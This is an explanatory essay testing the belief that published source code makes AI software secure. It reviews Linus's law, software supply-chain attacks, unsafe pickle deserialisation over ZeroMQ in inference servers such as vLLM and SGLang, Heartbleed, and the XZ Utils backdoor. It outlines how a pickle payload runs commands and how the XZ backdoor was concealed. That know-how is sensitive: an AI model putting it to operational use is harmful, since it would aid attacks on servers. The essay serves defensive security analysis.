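# Open-source transparency as a security assumption for AI software, and its limits

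## Why published source code is expected to be secure

Open-source software has source code (the text programmers write) that anyone may read, change and share. Much of the software that runs AI models is open source, including the servers that load models and answer requests, the mathematical libraries those servers use and the Linux systems they run on. Organisations that depend on this software seldom inspect it. Many assume that because anyone can read the code, somebody has already found its faults. Simson Garfinkel (1999), in *Open Source: How Secure?*, summarised this belief as "Source code breeds security" and admitted that he was losing faith in it.

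The belief that published source code is secure draws on two older, narrower ideas: Kerckhoffs's principle, from the military cryptography of the 1880s, and Linus's law, from the Linux project of the 1990s.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs's survey of army ciphers, *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), lists six requirements for a cipher system that commanders could use among themselves indefinitely. The second, which became famous, is that the system "must not require secrecy and can be stolen by the enemy" without harm (translation from Petitcolas, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, 2023). Only the key has to stay secret, and it is short, so the correspondents can memorise it and change it at will.

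Kerckhoffs had practical reasons. An army must hand its codebooks, tables and cipher machines to many officers, and it may lose a copy in any battle. He urged the War Ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly, even if neighbouring states copied it.

Kerckhoffs's principle is a requirement for designers, so an unpublished cipher can meet it, and publishing a cipher doesn't guarantee that it does. Bruce Schneier (2002), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, treated publication as a separate decision that helps only under certain circumstances. It helps in cryptography because a large group of people are able and willing to evaluate ciphers, and because other designers on the same side learn from the mistakes. Kerckhoffs had no such community. He instead expected open teaching to help because officers who had studied codebreaking would stop making the blunders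 that give keys away.

The principle also fits ordinary software less well than it fits ciphers. A cryptographer can reduce everything that must stay secret to one key, whereas most other systems, as Schneier noted, have many secrets that cannot be reduced this way. An AI server has passwords and keys too, but an attacker who finds a flaw that lets them run arbitrary commands on it may need none of them. The server's safety depends largely on not having such flaws, and publishing the code does not remove them.

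### Linus's law

The second idea comes from the programmer Eric Raymond, whose essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) tried to explain why Linux worked. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond described how Linus Torvalds, who began the project, sometimes released more than one version of the kernel a day and treated users as fellow developers. Raymond drew a law from this and named it after Torvalds: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In his more careful, formal version, a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly pin down almost every problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

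Raymond also argued that a larger group is more likely to include someone for whom a given bug is easy, because each user stresses the program in a slightly different way and each co-developer brings different tools and habits of thought. Torvalds accepted the idea but corrected one part of it, saying that the person who finds a problem is usually not the one who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

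The "eyeballs" in this account are mostly people who run the program, see it misbehave and then look for the cause. A security flaw may cause no misbehaviour until an attacker sends the one input that triggers it. Schneier (1999), in *Crypto-Gram*, concluded that "no amount of beta testing can ever uncover a security flaw". That is too strong, since testers do stumble on crashes that turn out to be exploitable, but Schneier identifies the weak point in applying the law to security. Raymond's evidence has the same limit. He cited Linux machines that ran for months or years without stopping, which measures reliability, and the chapter does not mention attackers.

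Raymond later combined the two ideas himself. After thieves published source code from Cisco's network routers in May 2004, he argued in *If only Cisco code had been open source* that open development forces designers to assume, as Kerckhoffs had demanded, that the enemy knows the system. He advised readers to "never trust closed source". His argument about designers' incentives is a plausible reason to distrust closed code, but it does not show that open code deserves trust.

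### Five conditions

Some cases support the belief that published source code is secure. David Wheeler's *Secure Programming for Linux and Unix HOWTO* describes one involving InterBase, Borland's database server. Between 1992 and 1994, Borland deliberately built in a backdoor, a hidden function that let any user take control of the database and sometimes of the whole machine. The backdoor remained for at least six years. Borland released the source code in July 2000, and by December volunteers on the Firebird project had found the backdoor. Attackers could have found it much earlier, because the password was readable in a simple text dump of the compiled program. Defenders rarely search through compiled code, so publishing the source gave them the same chance to find it.

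Someone did read the InterBase code, but nothing obliges anyone to read published code. Schneier claimed he could name a dozen open-source security libraries that nobody had ever evaluated. John Viega, in *The Myth of Open Source Security*, observed that programmers read other people's code mostly to adapt it to their own needs, and warned that the idea of many eyes can give users a false sense of security. His warning came true on a large scale in 2014 with Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that exposed the memory of web servers and had been in public code for two years. Steven Bellovin (2014), in *Open Source Quality Challenge Redux*, then rejected the claim that openness had kept basic errors out of such software, arguing that "what matters is that people really look".

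Publishing the source code of AI software protects users only if five conditions are met. Wheeler names three: people must review the code, they must know how to write secure programs, and fixes must come quickly and reach users. The fourth is that the ready-built files most people install must match the published source. The fifth is that every part of the software must have public source, which is often not the case.

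1. The relevant material is public. For an AI system this can mean compiled libraries and the trained model as well as the program code.
2. Someone competent reads it. Niche products, small teams and rare programming languages all reduce the number of readers, by Wheeler's account. Bellovin adds that most programmers, however brilliant, have never learned secure programming, and that reading by eye needs support from automated analysis tools.
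3. The software that users install comes from the code that people read. Wheeler raised this doubt about closed software, since few companies can be sure that the code they reviewed is the code in use. It applies to open projects too.
4. Whoever finds a flaw reports it, and a maintainer, a person with the right to accept changes or publish releases, repairs it. Elias Levy (2000), in *Wide Open Source*, pointed out that defenders learned of some holes in open-source programs only when an attacker's tools turned up on a compromised machine. Even friendly finders can fail here: Wheeler praised the auditors of the operating system OpenBSD but noted that they did not always tell the original developers what they had found, so that a flaw repaired in one system could survive in another.
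5. The repair reaches users before an attacker profits from the flaw. Schneier called the dangerous period the window of exposure, and *Crypto-Gram* (2000) counts it as open until the vendor has issued a patch and the administrator has installed it. In an open project the patch is itself public, and an attacker can study it to learn what was wrong.

Wheeler judged that a program is often less safe just after its source becomes public, because attackers can now read it too, but that over several years it has the potential to become much safer than a closed-source program.

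### Three threats

Reading source code is more useful against some kinds of threat than others. Programmers' accidental mistakes are present in both the public source and the installed file, and nobody has tried to hide them, so a competent reader has a fair chance of finding them. Rebuilding the file or checking its signature doesn't help, because a faithful copy of the code has the same flaws.

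Malicious changes accepted into the source are harder to catch. The attacker may be an insider, may have stolen a maintainer's account, or may have earned the maintainers' trust over years, as happened with the compression tool XZ Utils. Reviewers can then inspect some or all of the harmful code, but the attacker has written it to escape their notice.

Attackers can compromise how software is built or published while leaving its source code clean. According to *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026), they can subvert the tools, scripts or automated services that turn source code into an installable file, or steal a maintainer's credentials and upload a malicious file directly. *SoK* (Pohl, Novák and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the build of Ultralytics, a Python package that many developers use to recognise objects in images. Attackers poisoned a cache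 in the project's automated build process, and the published package contained functions that were absent from the source on GitHub, so reviewing that source would not have revealed them.

Industry has divided its defences in a similar way. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework of requirements for software integrity, and its threat overview sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. Version 1.0 covered tampering with the build but, according to SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, not unauthorised changes to the source. The current version, 1.2, has requirements for both.

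### The layers of an AI system

A company that runs its own AI assistant typically relies on eight layers of software and data. When an employee types a question, the application sends it to a gateway, which chooses a model and forwards the request to an inference server, the program that keeps the model in memory and produces the answer. The server uses PyTorch, a library for calculations on large arrays of numbers, and PyTorch calls libraries written for the graphics processor (GPU) to do the heaviest calculations.

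| Layer | Task | Example | Public source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Takes the question and shows the answer | A company's own assistant | Usually not |
| Gateway | Routes requests, holds access keys, tracks costs | LiteLLM | Yes, for the core |
| Inference server | Loads the model and generates text | vLLM, SGLang | Yes |
| PyTorch | Carries out the model's calculations | PyTorch | Yes |
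| Other Python packages | Read files, split text into tokens, handle web traffic | Transformers, FastAPI | Mostly |
| GPU libraries | Run the calculations on the graphics processor | NVIDIA's CUDA and cuDNN | Largely not, for NVIDIA |
| Operating system | Manages memory, files and network | Linux | Yes, apart from some drivers and firmware |
| Model weights | The numbers that the model learned in training | Qwen, Llama | Downloadable, but not source code |

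Public source thus covers most of the middle of the stack but less of its top and bottom. The usual Linux version of PyTorch depends on NVIDIA's compiled libraries, so a single command can install open and closed components together, which makes the boundary easy to miss. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, but nobody can read those numbers the way one reads a program.

### From a commit to an installed package

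Most of the Python layers reach a user's machine by the same route. Suppose a maintainer fixes a bug in a small package that splits long documents for a language model. The code is in a source repository, a public store of the project's files and their history, often on GitHub. The maintainer records the fix as a commit, which the repository identifies by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the data changes. Each commit's hash also covers the previous commit's hash, so nobody can quietly rewrite old history without changing every later hash. To prepare a release, the maintainer usually labels one commit with a version number, such as "version 1.4".

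Next, a build tool turns the source code into a release artifact, the file that users will download. The tool reads a file in the repository that lists the package's name, version, build tool and dependencies (the other packages it needs). For Python, the artifact is usually a wheel, an archive that is ready to install. The wheel of a simple package contains little more than copies of the source files. Many AI packages also have parts written in faster languages such as C++, and their wheels contain machine code that no reader can compare with the source by eye.

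It matters who builds a package from its source. The Linux distribution Debian builds packages on its own machines from source that developers submit. On PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, maintainers build the installable file, called a wheel, on a laptop or a rented service and upload the result. As Solarin and colleagues point out, the registry therefore has no authoritative record of how the file was built. Ordinary build steps can also add or alter files, so users cannot treat every difference between the wheel and the repository as a sign of tampering, and malicious additions are harder to spot. Pohl and colleagues cite a comparison of 93,252 artifacts from 2,438 popular Python packages with their repositories, in which 65% of the artifacts differed from the source.

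When a user types an installation command, the program pip looks up the available versions on PyPI, picks one that fits, works out its direct and indirect dependencies, and downloads a wheel for each package. According to SLSA, every dependency brings its own full set of threats. The user can also type the wrong package name. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* describes an attacker who uploaded a malicious package with a name similar to that of Browserify, a popular JavaScript tool.

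Before unpacking a wheel, pip compares its hash with the one that PyPI lists. A match means that the file did not change on the way from PyPI. It is not evidence that the file came from the source repository, because PyPI computes the same kind of hash for a malicious upload. A signature links the file to the owner of a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. However, someone who steals the private key can create signatures that pass the same check.

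A provenance attestation, which is a signed statement of the repository, commit and automated workflow that produced an artifact, comes closer to what a careful user would want. In the four registries that Solarin and colleagues studied, including PyPI and its JavaScript counterpart npm, only between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages had an attestation for their latest release, and between 14.7% and 42.4% lacked even a valid link to a repository. An attestation also covers only where the build ran and what it started from. If an attacker has poisoned the build's cache, the workflow can issue a genuine attestation for a malicious wheel.

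## An unsafe method copied between open-source AI inference servers

*ShadowMQ* (Lumelsky, 2025) describes a programming mistake that recurred in several of the best-known open-source inference servers. Avi Lumelsky works for Oligo Security, which sells software for monitoring running applications. The flaw was a few lines of Python, visible in public repositories, and Python's documentation warns about this class of error.

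### How a message becomes a command

A large model often does not fit on one GPU, so an inference server divides the work among several processes, sometimes on several machines. These processes constantly send one another requests, settings and intermediate results. Many servers send these messages with ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and encode them with Python's built-in pickle module. Pickle turns an object into a string of bytes (serialisation), and the receiving process uses it to turn the bytes back into an object (deserialisation).

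A message in JSON, a common text format, can only describe data such as words, numbers and lists. A pickle message also contains instructions for rebuilding an object, which Python executes while loading the message, according to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US body that coordinates vulnerability reports. One such instruction calls a named function with given arguments. Some objects cannot be rebuilt any other way, but this lets the sender choose which function the receiver runs.

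Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050* demonstrates the attack on Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models:

1. The attacker writes a small Python class with a method called `__reduce__`, which specifies how to rebuild the object. The method names the function `os.system`, which runs operating-system commands, and supplies a command.
2. The attacker pickles an object of this class, which yields a short string of bytes.
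3. The attacker looks for an open ZeroMQ socket (a connection point for messages) and sends the bytes to it.
4. The server calls `recv_pyobj`, a convenience function in pyzmq, the Python version of ZeroMQ. The function has two lines: it receives the bytes and passes them to `pickle.loads`.
5. `pickle.loads` calls `os.system`, and the command runs with all the rights of the server. Oligo's harmless command created an empty file.

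The server cannot inspect the object first, because the command runs before the object exists. The attack requires pickle, a socket the attacker can reach, and a server that accepts messages from anyone. Removing any one of these stops the attack, and the projects later chose different ones to remove.

### How the pattern spread

Meta introduced Llama Stack in July 2024. Oligo reported the flaw on 29 September, and on 10 October Meta released version 0.0.41, which used JSON instead. The flawed code had therefore been public for about three months at most. The flaw is listed as CVE-2024-50050 in the international catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Meta scored its severity at 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk scored it at 9.8. Meta's catalogue entry, reproduced by GCVE (2024), describes the socket as "potentially allowing for remote code execution".

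Oligo's researchers then searched other inference servers and found nearly the same code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, Modular's Max Server and Microsoft's research project Sarathi-Serve. Lumelsky attributes the resemblance to copying. The evidence is good for SGLang, whose vulnerable file begins with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Lumelsky also reports that Modular borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang. Lumelsky documents no such copying for Llama Stack and TensorRT-LLM, whose developers may have chosen the same function because it was convenient. The pyzmq maintainer agreed that `recv_pyobj` was unsafe for untrusted data, but considered it Meta's decision to use it on an open socket. The pyzmq project has since added a clear warning and safer examples to its documentation.

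When code is copied, fixes to the original don't reach the copy in the usual way. If SGLang had used vLLM's file as a dependency, a scanner that checks package names and versions against a list of known flaws could have flagged it. A pasted file has no package name or version of its own, so someone has to remember where it came from or recognise it.

| Software | CVE number | Time in public | Repair |
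|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | July to October 2024, at most | JSON replaced pickle |
| vLLM, older engine | CVE-2025-30165 | July 2024 to July 2025 | None; a newer engine took over |
| vLLM, Mooncake integration | CVE-2025-32444 | December 2024 to April 2025 | Version 0.8.5 |
| TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Start unknown; until spring 2025 | Signed messages; pickle stayed |
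| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Start unknown; until June 2025 | The data format msgpack replaced pickle |
| SGLang, file adapted from vLLM | None in Lumelsky's report | Start unknown | Incomplete in November 2025 |
| Sarathi-Serve | None in Lumelsky's report | Start unknown | None by November 2025 |

### Checking the repairs

Lumelsky's timeline lists the vLLM flaw as critical and "fixed" by the switch to a new engine. But the project's maintainers wrote in their advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), that they had "decided not to fix this issue" because the repair would be invasive and the old engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. That version came out in March 2025, two months before the disclosure. Users who turned the old engine back on still had the flaw, and the maintainers advised them to keep their machines on a secure network. OSV, a public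 database of flaws in open-source packages, now lists 0.10.0 as the first unaffected version.

The danger was also more limited than "critical" suggests. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025) gives the flaw a score of 8.0, which counts as high rather than critical. It affected only installations that split a model across several machines. The vulnerable machines connected outwards to a primary one, so an attacker first had to take over that primary machine or redirect the traffic.

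Lumelsky's timeline omits a worse vLLM flaw. vLLM can work with Mooncake, a system that moves data between the machines serving a model, and the integration code used pickle on sockets that accepted connections from any network. An early advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration*, warned that users could not restrict these sockets to a private network. A second advisory followed in April 2025, after someone noticed that a call to `recv_pyobj` in the same integration also loaded pickle data. OSV's *GHSA-hj4w-hm2g-p6w5* (2025) rates that flaw 10.0, the maximum. A search for "pickle" could easily have missed the call, which doesn't contain the word.

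NVIDIA kept pickle in TensorRT-LLM but added a check using an HMAC, a code that only a sender with a shared secret key can compute. An attacker who obtains the key can still pass this check. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting tensorrt-llm package* (2025) traces the flaw to a class named ZeroMqQueue. Sources also disagree on this flaw's severity. Lumelsky gives a score of 9.3 and credits the US National Vulnerability Database, whereas NVIDIA's own entry, reproduced by GCVE (2025), gives 8.8 and assumes that the attacker already has local access to the server.

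### The same mistake in 2026

In March 2026, CERT/CC published two more flaws in SGLang that combined pickle with ZeroMQ, CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060, both found by Igor Stepansky of Orca Security. According to *CVE-2026-3059* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the first flaw affected versions 0.5.5 to 0.5.9. Version 0.5.5 came out in November 2025, so SGLang released a new instance of the pattern in the same month that Lumelsky publicised the old ones. Version 0.5.10 fixed both flaws by early April.

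Researchers at Antiproof had reported three other SGLang flaws on 10 March and by 15 May had received neither a reply nor a patch. One of the flaws was in a socket that by default accepts connections only from the same machine. But every serving example in SGLang's installation guide used a setting that opens the socket to the network, so users who followed the guide lost that protection.

Two more disclosures came in July, again with no patch and no response from the maintainers. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) described another open ZeroMQ socket. The maintainers had started to move to msgpack, but pickle was still the default for messages between processes. Two weeks later CERT/CC listed six further flaws. One let attackers bypass a filter that SGLang's developers had added to block dangerous pickle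 instructions. The filter's list of forbidden functions was incomplete, and an attacker needed only one function that the developers had missed.

To fix two other pickle flaws, published in May 2026, NVIDIA's developers took the opposite approach and listed what a message may contain. Corgea traced the change through the public commits. The first version allowed anything whose name began with "torch", still a broad category, and a later commit narrowed the list to the specific types the program needs. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24220* (2026) described an unsafe ZeroMQ deserialisation in TensorRT-LLM's server for generating images and video.

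Other projects had the problem too. In April, OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) reported that KTransformers, another inference server, accepted pickle messages from any network on its scheduler's ZeroMQ socket. A very similar entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026), covered later versions in July. LMCache, which stores intermediate results for inference servers, followed in October, with OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) reporting unsafe deserialisation in versions from 0.3.9 until 0.5.6. LightLLM made the same error without ZeroMQ, by loading pickle data from a WebSocket, a type of connection common on the web, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-26220 Detail*. Copying therefore explains only part of the pattern, and developers also seem to repeat the mistake independently, because pickle is the easiest way to send a Python object and the network between their own machines feels private.

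That feeling is often wrong. Lumelsky found thousands of ZeroMQ sockets open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. Many other programs use ZeroMQ, so this figure does not measure how many AI servers are vulnerable. The US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no attacks exploiting the Llama Stack or TensorRT-LLM flaws when it assessed them on publication.

### What outsiders could do with the source

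Almost everything above depends on the code being public. Oligo could read Meta's and NVIDIA's server code without a contract with either company. Without the source, a researcher could have probed a server's sockets and perhaps found the flaw, but would have struggled to prove that one company had copied another's code. In SGLang, a comment at the top of the file revealed the copying. Public advisories and version histories also let others correct Oligo, as with the vLLM flaw that was never repaired.

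Antiproof independently identified CVE-2026-3059 and reported it one day before Orca published its own account, which suggests that skilled readers can find this kind of flaw quickly once they look. That is encouraging, but an attacker who read the same file could also have found it.

Most of those who found the vulnerabilities were security researchers, some of whom had products to sell. SGLang's list of adopters includes xAI, LinkedIn, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, which employ many people who could recognise `pickle.loads` on an open socket as unsafe. Perhaps some of them did, and closed the port on their own machines without reporting the problem, which would have protected only their employers.

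### Heartbleed

OpenSSL had a comparable problem a decade earlier, in far more widely used code. In 2011 a contributor, Robin Seggelmann, wrote an extension that lets two computers check that their encrypted connection is still active. One sends a short message and states its length, and the other returns the same message. The code did not check that the stated length matched the message. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever lay next to that byte in the server's memory, including passwords and private keys.

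Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, reviewed the code and accepted it on 31 December 2011. It reached users with version 1.0.1 in March 2012. The flaw was in the public repository for two years and three months before the project disclosed and repaired it on 7 April 2014. Neel Mehta of Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon had found it independently of each other, much as Orca and Antiproof later did with SGLang.

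Steve Marquess, who ran the OpenSSL Software Foundation, wrote in *Of Money, Responsibility, and Pride* (2014) that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one person working on it full time. Most of the foundation's income came from contract work, and it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. After Heartbleed, a group of large technology companies pledged money for OpenSSL and similar projects through the Linux Foundation.

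A lack of money is a less convincing explanation for the unsafe method in the inference servers, because Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft could all have afforded a review. Lumelsky blames the field's priorities, saying that developers compete on speed and borrow one another's designs to keep up. The copied files are consistent with this explanation, but Lumelsky doesn't support it with a comparison to slower-moving projects.

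### Testing Linus's law

Individual flaws cannot settle whether more readers make code safer, because someone can always reply that even Heartbleed was eventually found. Researchers have looked for a pattern across many flaws in three studies.

*Milk or Wine* (Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, 2006) examined whether OpenBSD becomes more secure with age. OpenBSD is a favourable case because of its auditors, whom Wheeler praised. The study covered fifteen versions over seven and a half years and established when each reported vulnerability had entered the code. Of those vulnerabilities, 62% were already there at the start of the period. People reported these old flaws less often over time, as one would expect if a limited stock was running out. Progress was slow, however, and the median lifetime of the old flaws was at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter did not have a count of how many people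 were searching, so a loss of interest among researchers could account for some of the decline. The study supports the idea that code improves under sustained attention, but cannot show how much attention is needed.

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams (2009) came closer to counting people in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, which used the change logs of the Linux kernel in Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 to compare files with known vulnerabilities to the rest. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Files that otherwise separate groups had worked on were also more likely to have one. Meneely and Williams took this finding as support for Linus's law, reasoning that a well-connected community catches more vulnerabilities.

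The first result counts less against the law than it seems to, because it concerns authors, whereas Raymond's argument was about testers and readers. A change log doesn't record how many people read a file without changing it. Large, complicated files also attract both more developers and more mistakes, and important files probably attract more people looking for flaws. Still, the correlation suggests that a long list of contributors is not a sign of safety.

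The largest of the three studies, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) by Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues, examined thousands of vulnerabilities in eleven open-source projects, including Linux, Firefox and OpenSSL. It estimated when each flaw began from the lines that the repair touched, using a weighted average of the dates when developers had last changed them. This method is unreliable for a single flaw but works well for the average of a large sample. On average, a flaw stayed in the code for about four years, ranging from roughly two in Chromium, the basis of Google's browser, to seven in OpenSSL.

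The flaws' lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that a flaw's chance of being repaired in the coming year does not depend on its age. With a mean lifetime of four years, that chance is about 22%, and 37% of the flaws remain after four years and 14% after eight. The years a flaw has already been exposed to readers therefore give little reason to expect that someone will find it soon. The figures include only flaws that somebody eventually repaired, so they leave out any that nobody has found.

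Chromium's developers rewrite their code more often than OpenSSL's, which removes old flaws along with old lines. This may help explain why flaws have shorter lifetimes in Chromium. Google's money and paid reviewers, which OpenSSL lacked, may also contribute, but Alexopoulos and colleagues did not measure how many people read either project's code.

A year for vLLM's old engine and a few months for Llama Stack seem short compared with the average age of the flaws in the study. The comparison is biased in their favor because vLLM only became public in 2023. No flaw in it could have reached that age yet, and any that eventually will are still in the code.

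## The XZ Utils backdoor

The flaws in the inference servers and in OpenSSL were accidents, but in February 2024 an attacker deliberately put a backdoor into XZ Utils, a set of compression tools included in nearly every Linux system, and so in most machines that serve AI models. The attacker used the name "Jia Tan", probably a pseudonym, and signed the malicious releases as one of the project's two maintainers, so there was no need to break into the project.

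### How Jia Tan became a maintainer

Lasse Collin had run XZ Utils for years, alone and unpaid. Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) dates Jia Tan's first patch to 29 October 2021. That patch and the next ones were harmless, and Collin began merging them in February 2022.

Two other people then complained on the project's mailing list. In April 2022 "Jigar Kumar" protested that patches waited there for years, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's. In May "Dennis Ens" asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version. Collin apologised, said he had too little time, and mentioned that Jia Tan might take a bigger role. In June Kumar wrote that there would be no progress without a new maintainer. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that XZ was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens sympathised and suggested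 that Collin hand over part of the work. The journalist Brian Krebs later noted that many of these email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Cox concludes that they were probably fakes, created to push Collin into giving Jia Tan more control.

By the end of December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Jia Tan could change the repository directly. Cox writes that Jia Tan first built a release in March 2023, but Collin corrects this in his XZ Utils review notes (2024). Jia Tan signed that release's version label in the repository, while Collin still made the archive users downloaded. Jia Tan made the archives for several later versions, and Collin has since checked those that preceded the backdoor and found nothing malicious.

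Jia Tan also used the new position to weaken an outside check. Google's OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source programs by feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how Jia Tan replaced Collin as XZ's main contact there in March 2023. In June a contributor called "Hans Jansen" supplied code that used ifunc, a Linux feature that lets a library choose between versions of a function as it loads. The backdoor would later depend on ifunc. In July Jia Tan asked OSS-Fuzz to switch ifunc off during its tests, citing a real incompatibility. A bot labelled the request ready to merge because it came from a recognised maintainer of the project, and the OSS-Fuzz team soon accepted it.

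Collin had kept reading Jia Tan's code. His notes cover the commits almost one by one and mention a change he reverted within days, a memory leak he fixed and several disagreements over style. Most of the work was sound, so he had good reason to trust Jia Tan.

### Where the backdoor was hidden

Jia Tan split the backdoor into two parts and put the larger one in two binary test files, which he or she added to the public repository on 23 February 2024. A compression library needs to be tested on damaged and unusual files, and XZ's documentation had long included a note that many of its test files were made by hand and had no better source code than the files themselves.

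The smaller part activated the rest. It was a modified build script, `build-to-host.m4`, and it was never in the repository. Jia Tan put it only in the release tarball, the archive of source files that most distributions download, when publishing version 5.6.0 the next day. When a distribution built its package from that tarball, the following happened:

1. The altered script searched the test files for a hidden marker and unscrambled the file that contained it into a second script.
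2. The second script checked its surroundings. It continued only on Linux machines with 64-bit x86 processors and the usual GNU tools, and only while building a package in the Debian or RPM format (Fedora uses RPM). Andres Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, suspected that the last condition was there to frustrate investigators.
3. It extracted compiled code from the other test file and linked it into liblzma, XZ's library.
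4. On an affected machine, the SSH server, through which administrators log in remotely, loaded this library as it started. SSH does not use XZ. But Debian, Fedora and some others had modified it to report to systemd, the program that manages services, and systemd's own library needed liblzma.
5. Through ifunc, the hidden code ran during loading and replaced a function that SSH uses to check login keys. From then on, anyone with one particular private key could send the server a command, and the server would run it with full rights before any login.

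Hardly any SSH server administrators would have listed the compression library liblzma as a dependency. It was a transitive dependency, needed only through another package.

### Why the extra file looked normal

Many C programs use an old set of build tools called Autotools, which generate a long script that examines the user's machine and adapts the build to it. Developers usually generate the script themselves and include the resulting files in the tarball, so that users do not need Autotools. People therefore expect the tarball to contain many files that are not in the repository.

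In *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Otto Kekäläinen (2025) lists these additions for a later, clean version of XZ. One generated script has 26,434 lines and another has 11,524. The dozens of other files include a legitimate, 274-line copy of `build-to-host.m4`. Jia Tan had also set the repository to ignore any file of that name. Lins and colleagues treat this as an essential step of the attack, but Collin considers the instruction correct because Autotools create the file afresh each time. The attacker could therefore keep the file out of the repository through ordinary housekeeping, without making a suspicious change.

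The practice was common well beyond XZ. Lins and colleagues traced the sources of about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting platform generates from the repository. About 42 came from tarballs that developers had uploaded or from separate download sites, and the origin of the other nine was unclear.

### Half a second

Freund develops the database PostgreSQL at Microsoft and does not consider himself a security researcher. In March 2024 he noticed that SSH logins on his Debian test systems were using too much processor time. The server used to take 0.3 seconds to refuse a login attempt, but now it took 0.8. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory. The delay came from the backdoor, which searched long tables of function names each time SSH started.

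Freund first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's package, but then found that the project's own tarballs contained a line missing from the original version of the build script. He warned Debian and other distributions privately on 28 March and published his findings the next day, 34 days after the release of 5.6.0.

By then the backdoored versions were in Debian's unstable and testing branches, in Fedora's development version and the beta of Fedora 40, and in openSUSE Tumbleweed, as LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reported. Kali Linux had shipped them too, as had Arch, Gentoo and NixOS, where the attack on SSH could not work because those three did not connect SSH to systemd. Most of the affected systems were pre-release or fast-moving versions that few companies run on servers, and Jia Tan was trying to get the backdoor into versions that more companies run.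 Cox records emails to a Fedora developer from 27 February, a request by Hans Jansen on 25 March that Debian adopt version 5.6.1, and a similar request to Ubuntu from Jia Tan on the day Freund raised the alarm.

### What other checks would have found

A person who read only the repository would have seen two unreadable test files and some plausible code. According to Collin's notes, the project's test script automatically picks up new files in the folder that held them, so they needed no new code. This weakens Kekäläinen's suggestion that a fellow XZ developer might have become suspicious because Jia Tan added test data without any code to test it.

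The repository did contain one act of sabotage in plain text. In late February Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a small program in the build instructions. This kept the program from compiling, so the build always treated Landlock, a Linux feature for confining programs, as unavailable. The commit lists Collin as committer, and Cox thinks he probably overlooked the full stop. If so, even the person who knows the code best can miss a single character, and careful reading is a poor defence against a trusted colleague.

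Comparing the tarball with the repository would have exposed the build script, but among tens of thousands of other generated lines. Kekäläinen, who has packaged software for Debian for years, concluded that a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted it. The one small oddity was a serial number in the file's header, which read 30 instead of the genuine version's 3. On the day of the disclosure, mdeslaur (2024) commented in *A backdoor in xz* that people had found the code easily because the tarball did not match the repository, but by then Freund had told them where to look.

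Collin had once made a better comparison. Before the release of version 5.4.5, he built his own tarball and compared it with Jia Tan's file by file. He found incorrect file permissions, questioned Jia Tan about them and let the release go ahead because nothing else was wrong. Two tarballs made with the same tools should contain the same generated files, so this method removes most of the irrelevant differences that defeated Kekäläinen's packager. It would very probably have revealed the altered script in 5.6.0.

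Rebuilding the package from the tarball would not have revealed the backdoor. Lins and colleagues point out that a reproducible build, which gives an identical result every time, also reproduces the backdoor if it starts from a compromised tarball. XZ was a model project for reproducible builds, and Jia Tan's second patch, in November 2021, fixed an apparent reproducibility problem.

Rebuilding from the repository is more promising. Julien Malka, a NixOS developer, tried it in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (2025). Malka built version 5.6.1 twice, once from the maintainer's tarball and once from the archive that GitHub generates from the repository. The two copies of liblzma were identical, because the malicious script had checked whether it was running in a Debian or RPM package build and, finding neither, had stopped. After Malka set a variable that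 RPM builds use, the copy from the repository was 210 kilobytes, while the copy from the tarball was 258 kilobytes and contained a function known from analyses of the backdoor.

The experiment shows that the method can work, but only on a system that the attacker meant to infect. Debian or Fedora could have caught the backdoor this way, but on NixOS the two files would have matched. Malka also acknowledges a circular problem, since NixOS uses XZ to unpack the source code of other programs and a malicious copy could in theory interfere with the second build.

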